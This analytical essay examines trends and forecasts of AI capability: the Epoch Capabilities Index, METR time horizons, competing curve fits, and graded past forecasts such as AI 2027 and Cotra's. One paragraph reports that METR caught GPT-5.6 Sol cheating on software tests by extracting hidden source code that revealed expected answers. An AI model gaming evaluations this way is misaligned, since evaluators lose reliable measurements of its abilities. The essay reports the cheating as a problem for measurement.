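Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so no single test can follow progress for long. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines nearly 40 of them, using the method that Ho and colleagues developed in 2025. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with ability. Epoch AI looks for the values of θ, a and b that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Two models can then have comparable abilities even if they never took the same test, as long as other models took both tests. Finally, Epoch AI stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

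GPT-5 mini, at 142 points, scored 78% on a set of mock competition problems but only 19% on FrontierMath. GPT-5 nano, at 139 points, scored 8% on FrontierMath. If those two FrontierMath scores are typical, a 14-point gain would raise a model's FrontierMath score from 8% to about 88%, after which the test could measure little further progress.

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, a speed-up of about 90%, according to Epoch AI. It warns that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. Epoch AI also found a 40% speed-up in METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024. The first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer, came out in September 2024. Since then, the best ECI score has risen in a straight line at 14 points a year, while models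 that don't reason have gained 6 points a year, Epoch AI reports.

The index shows one speed-up followed by a steady pace. But Ho and colleagues caution that their test for acceleration assumes a single break in the trend, and real accelerations may be more gradual.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether AI progress has sped up. It fits eight curves to the early part of each record, checks how well they predict the following six months, adds one more observation and repeats. On the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. Several steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI can't give a precise growth rate. None of the eight curves flattens towards a ceiling,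 so the test provides little evidence on whether progress is levelling off.

The fourth record, from a benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, a setting that developers have not trained for much. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. But the result fits the concern that the acceleration may be limited to some kinds of work. The other three records mostly cover programming and mathematics, and AI progress may not have sped up on work whose results are harder to check.

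### Has Anthropic sped up again?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on the company's internal data. Its main result, as quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR thinks most of the current speed-up probably comes from Anthropic's use of AI in research.

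One reason for caution is that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports two of METR's own caveats: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth in 2023–2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

Naam adds that Anthropic started behind the leading companies, so much of its acceleration was catching up. This would explain how Anthropic sped up while Epoch AI's record, which follows whichever company is ahead, kept rising at the same rate. METR also counted unreleased models. Zvi concedes that, with public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump on an otherwise unchanged trend.

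### What a point on the index means

Unlike a gap in Elo ratings, a gap in ECI points has no direct meaning. The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where modelling assumptions determine the size of a point, and going from 115 to 130 may not be the same gain in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. If the index rises by a steady 14 points a year, models' odds of success on tests like these multiply by a similar factor each year, but their usefulness may not grow by equal amounts.

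Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 8 points a year, the horizon would double every 7.5 months, and at 14 points a year, every 4.3 months. The first is close to METR's original doubling time, and the second to its doubling time since 2023. The rule comes from models that METR had tested, so the match isn't independent confirmation.

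If each five-point rise in the index always corresponds to one doubling of the time horizon, a steady rise in the index means exponential growth in the horizon. METR's doubling times can still get shorter from row to row, because a trend line that starts in 2019 averages slow early years with faster later ones. A later start date leaves out more of the slow years, so the doubling time is shorter even if the pace changed only once.

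The number of index points needed to double the time horizon may also change. A two-year task might need hardly any skill that a one-year task doesn't. Suppose that the first doubling takes five points and each later one takes 10% fewer than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take only 50 points in total, so if the index rose by 14 points a year, the horizon would become infinite in about three and a half years. The models' ability would still be rising at the same rate, but human time would no longer be a useful measure of difficulty.

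### The case for levelling off

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that METR's data support a plateau about as well as they support exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and found an inflection point of 6 June 2025. The curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

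Later measurements are strong evidence against this curve. A logistic's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point. Ge and colleagues give no figure for the ceiling, but METR's original tasks allow an estimate. On those tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes in August. The value at the June inflection point should lie between them, which puts the ceiling at three to four and a half hours. Opus 4.5, released in the same month as the last model in their data, was already above that ceiling at 289 minutes (4.8 hours) on the same tasks, although its margin of error was wide.

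On the enlarged set of tasks, the same reasoning gives a ceiling of four to seven hours. In 2026, METR put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Even half that figure would be above the ceiling.

The curve fitted so well partly because of how Ge and colleagues measured the error. They squared the difference in raw minutes, so the long horizons of recent models dominate the result. A 10% error is 0.2 seconds for GPT-2 and 17 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. After squaring, the second error counts about 27 million times as much as the first. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, where equal percentage errors count equally. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and say they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

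Their other model has a more interesting explanation for the trend. It splits a model's horizon into two parts:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability comes from ordinary training, and reasoning ability comes from training a model to think through problems. Each follows its own logistic curve, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. In the fit, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning ability was projected to pass its own in June 2026. On this account, scaling up models drove growth until scaling became too expensive, and gains from reasoning came just soon enough to keep the trend line straight. Without another advance of similar size, progress would flatten.

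Ge and colleagues support this with a theorem about multiplying several S-curves whose inflection points are evenly spaced. Before the first inflection point, the product of k curves grows like e^(kx), where x is time. After the last, it stays between a quarter of its maximum and the maximum. In between, it grows more and more slowly. With three curves spaced four units of time apart, the product grows about 20-fold per unit at first, then 7-fold, then 2.7-fold, and then nearly stops. With noisy data, someone could easily mistake the first part of this growth for a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

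However, the theorem doesn't fit the recent past very well. The percentage growth rate of a product of plain S-curves can only fall, but METR's time horizons have been growing faster. The fitted model avoids this problem because, with the "1 +" in its formula, reasoning can contribute almost nothing at first and then add a burst of growth.

That model is easier to reconcile with the Mythos result than the simple curve is, because its projection stays close to METR's original exponential until July 2026. Extending METR's 196-day doubling time from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives a horizon of roughly six hours by then, so both projections were too low. But the reasoning term can grow by less than a factor of two after its inflection point, and the base term by at most a factor of two after its own. Together, these limits allow less than a fourfold increase from July 2026, to about 26 hours at most.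 If the reported work-week horizon is right and comparable with the older figures, this model has failed too.

### Four curves through the same data

The reanalysis that found a 4.3-month doubling time also tests whether METR's data can show which kind of growth is happening. Like Nguyen and Fithian's analysis, it uses item response theory and lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. It then fits four curves to ability over time: linear, quadratic, power-law and saturating. A linear rise in ability means exponential growth in the horizon, while the quadratic curve accelerates and the saturating curve levels off. A power law can accelerate or slow down, and the fitted one accelerates.

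All four describe the data about equally well, but they imply quite different dates for reaching a given 50% horizon:

| Growth in ability | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
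| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

Some forecasters associate a 125-year horizon with a fully automated programmer. The three curves that keep rising reach a one-month horizon at dates less than a year apart, and the 125-year horizon at dates two and a half years apart. As the post states, its intervals are too narrow because it treats the human times as exact.

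The post scores each curve by how well it predicts individual results left out of the fit. This is a weak test of the trend's shape, since each model's remaining results already show roughly how capable it is. Epoch AI predicts later models from earlier ones, which is closer to what a forecaster has to do. A commenter from METR also objected that some of the curves would probably fit badly if they covered models back to 2019. When the post's author added the older models, the four curves still fitted about equally well, but all of them fitted less well at a kink in the trend around the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

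The post also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date, but the data barely changed the estimated date from the one implied by the starting assumptions.

### Much shorter horizons at 80%

The same post claims that METR overstates 80% horizons by about a factor of ten. METR originally reported around 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The post's calculation gives 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, but only 0.8 minutes for a task picked at random.

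Those two figures differ because hard tasks lower the average more than easy ones raise it. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty, but half the tasks of that length are much easier and half are much harder. It might succeed at 99% of the easy ones and 17% of the hard ones, which averages 58%. Its average would return to 80% only on much shorter tasks. At 50%, the effects cancel out, since chances of 95% and 5% still average 50%.

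The reasoning is sound, but people from METR replied that their curve already accounts for most of this. METR fits it to every attempt at tasks of a given length, easy or hard, so the variation in difficulty makes the curve shallower and shortens the 80% horizon. The post's author agreed that it was wrong to describe METR's figure as the one for a task of average difficulty.

A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The disagreement probably arises because the post treats errors in experts' estimates of task length as real differences in difficulty, which makes success look less predictable than it is. In the comments, the post's figure for what seems to be Opus 4.5 is five minutes, compared with METR's 42. METR has the stronger argument, though the post's claim that nobody can estimate 80% horizons well from the public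 data is probably right.

Even a large error here would have little effect on the forecast dates. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, the trend line moves down but keeps its slope. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, or about 14 months at 4.3 months per doubling. The post says that the correction delays its dates by no more than about a year, but its own tables show delays of 10 to 20 months. The delays are longest for the linear trend because it doesn't speed up over time.

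### Why would the line be straight?

If a long task is a chain of n steps and a model fails each step with probability P, its chance of completing the task is (1 − P)^n, which drops to one half at about 0.69/P steps. A model that gets 99% of steps right can complete 69 steps half the time, and one that gets 99.9% right can complete 693. Halving the error rate doubles this length, so the length grows exponentially if errors fall by a constant percentage each year. Sinha and colleagues, in a 2025 study cited by Ge and colleagues, similarly argue that shrinking gains in accuracy on single steps can still produce exponential growth in the length of tasks.

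The chain is only a rough description of METR's results. With a constant error rate, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, but it is typically a fifth. Repeated attempts at a task also tend to all succeed or all fail, which random errors would not explain. One can keep the formula by treating P as the share of possible steps that a model hasn't learned.

Errors might fall steadily because developers' inputs grow exponentially. Under Ho and colleagues' formula, multiplying training compute by the same factor each year adds the same amount to ability each year, so steady gains last only as long as compute keeps growing at that rate.

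An upward bend can appear even when none of the underlying trends has changed. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) gives an example from AI companies' revenue. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger share of the total, combined growth rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. Epoch AI's separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models have a similar effect, because the record bends upwards where the steeper line overtakes the other.

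The faster pace since 2024 may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* links it to spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. When this training used only a small part of the computing budget, developers could expand it much faster than the budget. Raising its share of a fixed budget from 1% to 50% is a 50-fold increase that cannot be repeated. The post therefore predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November 2026 shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

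## How accurate have past extrapolations been?

Extending steady trends has predicted the cost of many technologies fairly well, at least over a few years. The record for AI is much shorter. Extrapolations of AI test scores have often been close to the actual scores, but forecasts of what those scores would lead to have been less accurate.

### Sixty-two technologies and six rules

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six forecasting rules on the costs of 62 technologies, including transistors and beer. Each record covers 10 to 39 years. They used hindcasting, which means they fitted each rule to the data before a chosen past year and compared its forecasts with the actual costs after that year.

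Two of the rules were about equally accurate, with Wright's law slightly ahead of a generalised Moore's law. Under the generalised Moore's law, cost falls by the same percentage every year. Under Wright's law, which dates from 1936 and first described aircraft costs, cost falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

Under Moore's law, progress depends only on the date, while under Wright's law it slows down if production does. The two are hard to tell apart in past data because production in most of these industries also grew exponentially. If cost falls as e^(−at) and cumulative production grows as e^(gt), then cost is proportional to cumulative production raised to the power −a/g, which is Wright's law. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that when one law forecast too much progress, the other usually did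 too, and by a similar amount. Agreement between the two is therefore weak evidence that a forecast is right. Most of the growth in AI training compute comes from higher spending, so forecasting AI progress by date means assuming that spending will keep rising.

Nordhaus proposed a third rule that combines time and production. It fitted past data well, but its errors on new data were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. Among the remaining rules, the choice of rule affected forecast error about a tenth as much as the choice of technology.

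### How quickly errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong such forecasts should be. They treat the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here μ is the average yearly change and n_t is a random shock with standard deviation K. Shocks are permanent, so a forecast starts from the latest cost and not from an old trend line. To forecast τ years ahead, they add τ times the average of the last m yearly changes. With K estimated from the same m changes, the expected squared error is

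average of (error/K)² = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ in the last bracket comes from new shocks adding up over time, and the τ²/m comes from error in the estimated average yearly change, which is repeated in every year of the forecast.

Six yearly observations give five changes, so m is 5. The last bracket is then 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 10 for five years ahead. That makes the squared error 8.3 times as large, and the typical error about 2.9 times as large. More history helps most with distant forecasts:

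| Years ahead | Error relative to one year, m = 5 | m = 16 | Unlimited history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 9.1 | 6.5 | 4.5 |

Farmer and Lafond checked the formula with more than 6,000 hindcasts for 53 technologies. Errors grew with τ at about the predicted rate, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted, apparently because good and bad years come in runs. A version of the model that allows for runs matched the data well.

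Dates are easier to forecast when the trend is fast. The cost of transistors fell at a logarithmic rate of 0.50 a year. A ten-year forecast based on the whole record is typically off by a factor of about 3.3, which equals only 2.4 years of progress. Solar panels improved at only 0.10 a year, so their smaller typical error, a factor of 2.1, equals seven or eight years of progress.

In these data, forecasts based on the last 16 yearly changes were more accurate than those based on fewer. This is a reason to prefer METR's long trend since 2019 to its steeper trend since 2024, though events in 2026 fit the steeper trend better.

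These results have limitations. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and excluded 13 that had not clearly improved, including nuclear power, which got more expensive. Most of their data are costs of a fixed unit, such as a transistor or a kilowatt-hour, but an AI system's ability has no such unit. Beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although few of the records are long enough to test this. Still, a mechanical rule with known errors compares well with some expert judgement. For several decades, expert forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

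### How often do trends jump?

A random walk with modest shocks does not allow for an invention that produces a century's worth of progress at once. AI Impacts searched 38 historical trends for such inventions in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020). It measures a jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend the progress arrived. Suppose a quantity had been growing by two units a year when it reached 600, and five years later it reached 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large.

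Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had a large one. Many of these jumps depend on patchy early data. When AI Impacts counted only large jumps that clearly broke a well-established trend, it found 14 in 12 of the trends, about a third of the total, and traced them to ten events. Nuclear weapons produced one of the biggest jumps, equal to about 7,000 years of progress in explosive energy per unit of weight. AI Impacts picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so a third is closer to an upper limit than an estimate for technology in general.

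Whether a change counts as a jump can also depend on the curve assumed for the past trend. The size of the Royal Navy's largest ships made eleven jumps of more than ten years of progress if growth was linear or exponential, but none if it was hyperbolic, a kind of superexponential growth.

Neither of the two AI cases contained a jump equal to ten years of progress. The cases were the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018 and AlexNet's result on ImageNet, which had only two earlier years for comparison. But AI Impacts' way of measuring jumps doesn't suit the fastest AI trends. If a time horizon doubles every four months, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, or a factor of a billion. On that trend, a sudden hundredfold improvement would not count even as a moderate jump.

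Lasting changes of pace are more relevant to AI. After a record-breaking flight in 1956, growth in the airspeed record went from 16 to 129 miles per hour per year. The doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43 soon after the printing press was introduced. In 1987, the highest known temperature for superconductivity began rising about fourteen times as fast. Continuity from one year to the next is therefore a reasonable default, but a constant pace is a much stronger assumption.

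### Scoring forecasts of AI

Extrapolating a steep trend can be badly misleading, as training compute shows. In 2018, OpenAI reported that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months. Over six years, that rate would produce growth of about 2.4 million-fold, while the four- to fivefold annual growth that later studies found would produce 4,000- to 16,000-fold. Growth may have slowed, or OpenAI's sample may have overstated it to begin with. Either way, a check on the budget would have ruled out the extrapolation, because even with chips improving by 49% a year, a training run that cost $1 million in 2018 would have had to cost over $200 billion by 2024.

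Forecasts of test scores have been more accurate. In a survey by AI Digest, 421 people predicted what the best scores would be at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts with the results. OpenAI's o3 model raised several scores while the survey was open, so the starting scores below include o3's results.

| Test | Start | Median forecast | Result | Forecast gain ÷ actual gain |
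|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.8 |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.6 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.7 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |

Forecasters overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score by seven points, which means they expected nearly twice the improvement that took place, as the last column shows. Some predicted a score near the ceiling, arguing that scores rise quickly in the steep part of an S-curve. They may have set the ceiling too high, since all the models that Epoch AI has run on the test have together solved only 87% of its problems.

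Respondents were less accurate on questions other than the benchmarks. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was several months old. Respondents also overestimated public concern. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

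Most respondents were AI enthusiasts, and half of them expected machines that could do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. But those who gave later dates scored about as well on the survey, so a good score for 2025 is little evidence of whose long-range view is right.

### How AI 2027 is doing

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, describes AI systems taking over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpassing people. It is easier to grade than most scenarios, whose writers can say they were only illustrating a possibility. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, explains that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing.

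In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project assessed its own forecasts. It gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means it moved half as fast. Progress in 2025 was about 65% of the forecast pace when averaged by category. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, but the group thinks this gives too much weight to computing power, the subject of seven predictions.

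Individual results varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The estimated speed-up of AI research from using AI was far behind the prediction, mainly because the group had since decided that its estimate for early 2025 was too high. Calling this slow progress is a little misleading, because the error was in the starting point.

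METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as a typical run of the group's model forecast, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve in the group's published chart, which contained an error.

In August 2026 the group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70 and 90%, with 75% as a working figure. The group also removed older predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. Some of the increase probably comes from dropping SWE-bench Verified, which had been one of the worst misses, rather than from faster AI progress.

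A pace of 65% delays the scenario's dates less than the figure might suggest. The events it placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 if nothing else changed. The forecasters have moved their own dates about as much in response to a few months of data. They pushed them back during 2025, then brought them forward again in early 2026. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

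### A forecast of 24 hours

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological-anchors forecast, predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest at the time, at just under five hours. METR's long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra allowed for faster recent growth and chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours.

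She gave up on the forecast within two months. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who had since joined METR, explains that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached a time horizon of about 12 hours. METR had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least once. She now guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by December, though it might no longer be measurable by then.

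The time horizon soon became hard to measure. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the horizon estimates ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating, and that METR considered none of them reliable. A forecast of 24 hours would have been about twice the lowest estimate and less than a tenth of the highest.

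Cotra's January median now looks too low. If the work-week horizon that Faisal reported in November means 40 hours on comparable tasks, the forecast fell short by less than one doubling, or under three months of progress at the reported rate. Her revised figure of 100 hours may turn out too high, because going from 40 to 100 hours would take nearly five months at the same rate and only six weeks of the year remained.

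Cotra had also made ten predictions about specific achievements, giving five an 80% chance of happening by the end of 2026 and the other five a 20% chance. Her August review, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), concludes that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had expected. Progress was furthest ahead in mathematics, where several systems got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. No AI had organised a wedding, and she was unsure about a child's birthday party.

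Based on Cotra's probabilities, five of the ten milestones should be reached by December. By August, two clearly had been, and she thought another two probably had been, at least in spirit. That is modestly ahead of schedule. Cotra also notes that she chose milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

### Getting the slope, the end or the meaning wrong

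These misses have different causes, and more data would not fix all of them. Cotra's 2020 forecast got the rate of algorithmic progress wrong, an error that better measurements could have prevented.

Sometimes a forecast starts from the right growth rate, but the rate doesn't last. In 2005, someone who assumed that CPU performance per dollar would keep doubling every year would have expected a thousandfold gain over the next ten years. By Coyle and Hampton's figures, the actual gain was about eightfold. Fitting the earlier data more carefully would not have helped, because the forecaster had to know that chips were about to reach a limit on heat.

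People can also draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate forecast. Computers reached Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed roughly when he predicted, at least for arithmetic, but that speed alone did not give them human abilities. In a more recent example, RE-Bench, a score of 1 is a baseline set by human experts. The median forecast of 1.1 was therefore in effect a correct prediction that AI would beat those experts at machine-learning research problems in 2025. But AI still was not doing most machine-learning research. In its review of that year, AI Futures Project found that AI was helping a lot with coding but less with the rest of AI research.

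### Who has been more wrong?

On measured AI performance since 2024, people who expected a slowdown have done worse than people who extended the trend. The logistic curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data had a ceiling that new models broke within months. But "the trend" allows a wide choice of forecasts. GPT-6 Astra came out a little over nine months after Opus 4.5. Starting from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours on METR's enlarged set of tasks, the three growth rates that METR published in January would have predicted these horizons for it:

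| Data used | Doubling time | Predicted horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | about 14 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | about 24 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 48 hours |

The reported work week is closest to the forecast from the steepest and shortest trend, which is the one that Farmer and Lafond's results would have given reason to distrust. However, one model is weak evidence because the starting value has such a wide margin of error.

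People who expected progress to outpace the trend have a poor record too. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress in 2025 than actually occurred. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of public forecasts, includes Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year, and rates it mostly false. It also lists a 60% forecast that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, and none did.

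Extrapolations may be more likely to prove too optimistic over longer periods. Most scored AI forecasts cover only a year or two, which leaves little time for shortages of money or chips to slow a trend. The CPU trend looked just as dependable until about 2005, and Farmer and Lafond's long-range forecasts are also slightly biased toward optimism.

### The forecasts people remember

Any list of famous forecasts overstates how well forecasting works, because forecasts often become famous by succeeding. The usual example in AI is Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about the years to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises the essay for getting nearly everything right, while listing some misses. Kokotajlo predicted that American limits on chip exports would come in 2024 and that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. The essay is still impressive,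 but many other people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and hardly anyone has gone back to grade their forecasts.

People remember spectacular failures as well as successes, so the bias doesn't always favour the forecasters. A list fixed before the results were known is a fairer sample. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* used such a list, the technologies that *MIT Technology Review* had picked as coming breakthroughs, and found the magazine's forecasts were poor.

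Grading a fixed list of predictions still requires judgment about what counts as a success. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight major predictions from a 2024 essay that forecast human-level AI by 2027. It rates three as on track and one as clearly wrong, and leaves the other four undecided. It does at least state in advance what evidence would change each verdict.

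## What must be assumed to turn a trend into a date?

A forecaster who wants a date from a trend has to pick a starting point, a growth rate, a curve and a target, and then assume that nothing disturbs the growth on the way. METR's time horizon is a convenient example because the basic calculation is so short. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. A working month is 167 hours, which is 13.9 times as long, or 3.8 doublings. METR's three published doubling times give three dates:

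- At 89 days per doubling (the rate since 2024), it takes 338 days, until January 2027.
- At 131 days (the rate since 2023), it takes 498 days, until June 2027.
- At 196 days (the rate since 2019), it takes 745 days, until February 2028.

The starting point is also uncertain, because METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. At 131 days per doubling, a true horizon of 5 hours would put the month-long horizon in November 2027, and one of 66 hours would put it in July 2026, which has already passed. If the projection starts instead from the work-week horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the three rates put the month-long horizon in March, May and October 2027. Those dates are closer together mainly because fewer doublings remain.

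### Which choice moves the date most?

The table below keeps the 12-hour starting point and varies the other assumptions. In the last two columns, the first doubling takes 131 days. Each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before in one column, and 10% more in the other.

| Target | Doublings | 89 days | 131 days | 196 days | 131 days, shortening | 131 days, lengthening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
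| One month, 50% success | 3.8 | Jan 2027 | Jun 2027 | Feb 2028 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 |
| One month, 80% | 7.1 | Nov 2027 | Aug 2028 | Dec 2029 | Dec 2027 | Jul 2029 |
| One year, 50% | 7.4 | Nov 2027 | Sep 2028 | Jan 2030 | Jan 2028 | Oct 2029 |
| Ten years, 50% | 10.7 | Sep 2028 | Dec 2029 | Nov 2031 | Jul 2028 | Jun 2032 |
| One month, 98% | 13.1 | Apr 2029 | Oct 2030 | Feb 2033 | Oct 2028 | Jan 2035 |
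| 125 years, 50% | 14.3 | Aug 2029 | Mar 2031 | Oct 2033 | Nov 2028 | Aug 2036 |

For a one-month horizon at 50% reliability, changing the growth rate moves the date by 13 months, while bending the curve moves it by two or three months either way. Changing the target has a much larger effect. In the 131-day column, going from one month to 125 years adds almost four years, and going from 50% to 98% reliability adds more than three. The curve becomes important only for distant targets, such as the 125-year horizon, where it makes a difference of nearly eight years.

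The table's reliability rows depend on the assumption that the 80% horizon stays at about a tenth of the 50% horizon, as it was for Opus 4.6, which had an 80% horizon of little more than an hour. On METR's standard curve, the slope that gives this ratio also implies a 98% horizon of only about a minute for Opus 4.6, but nobody has measured that. According to METR, estimating a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, and almost none of them could be faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

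### A month of what?

One of the main researchers behind the time-horizon paper set out its limitations in a January 2026 note for METR. All the tasks in METR's main collection are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others. METR can't tell whether a model with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone or only with the usual feedback from a manager, because none of its tasks includes a back-and-forth with a person.

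A long horizon also doesn't mean that people can hand over every shorter task. Some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, especially if mistakes are serious and hard to spot. And doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation, because a model that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix.

Horizons in other fields can be much shorter. METR found that they were similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. If horizons in both fields grow at the same rate, computer use lags by five to seven doublings, or about two years at 131 days per doubling. Performance was worse still at making coffee in the real world, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes.

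Even within software, the kind of task can matter more than the date. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts time horizons of years to decades at 50% reliability by the end of 2026, on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability on the same tasks, it predicts hours or days. Two forecasters could therefore describe the same model as doing years of work or only hours of work, depending on the reliability they require.

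The gap Naam describes between METR's chart and real work is a serious problem for anyone who treats the one-month row as the arrival of an artificial employee. It matters less for METR's narrower claim about the slope of the long-run trend. The METR researcher also stands by 2030, the date this slope gave for a one-month horizon.

That 2030 date is two years later than the table's date for the same growth rate because the table starts from Opus 4.6, which was well above the long-run line. Continuing that line assumes that the lead will disappear, while starting from the latest model assumes that it will last.

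### Will the inputs keep growing?

Every date in the table assumes that money, chips and research effort keep growing as they have, or that something else makes up for any slowdown. When the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, graded its 2025 predictions, it expected growth in both training compute and the number of human researchers to slow. In a reply to a reader, the group added that it projects slower growth the further ahead it looks.

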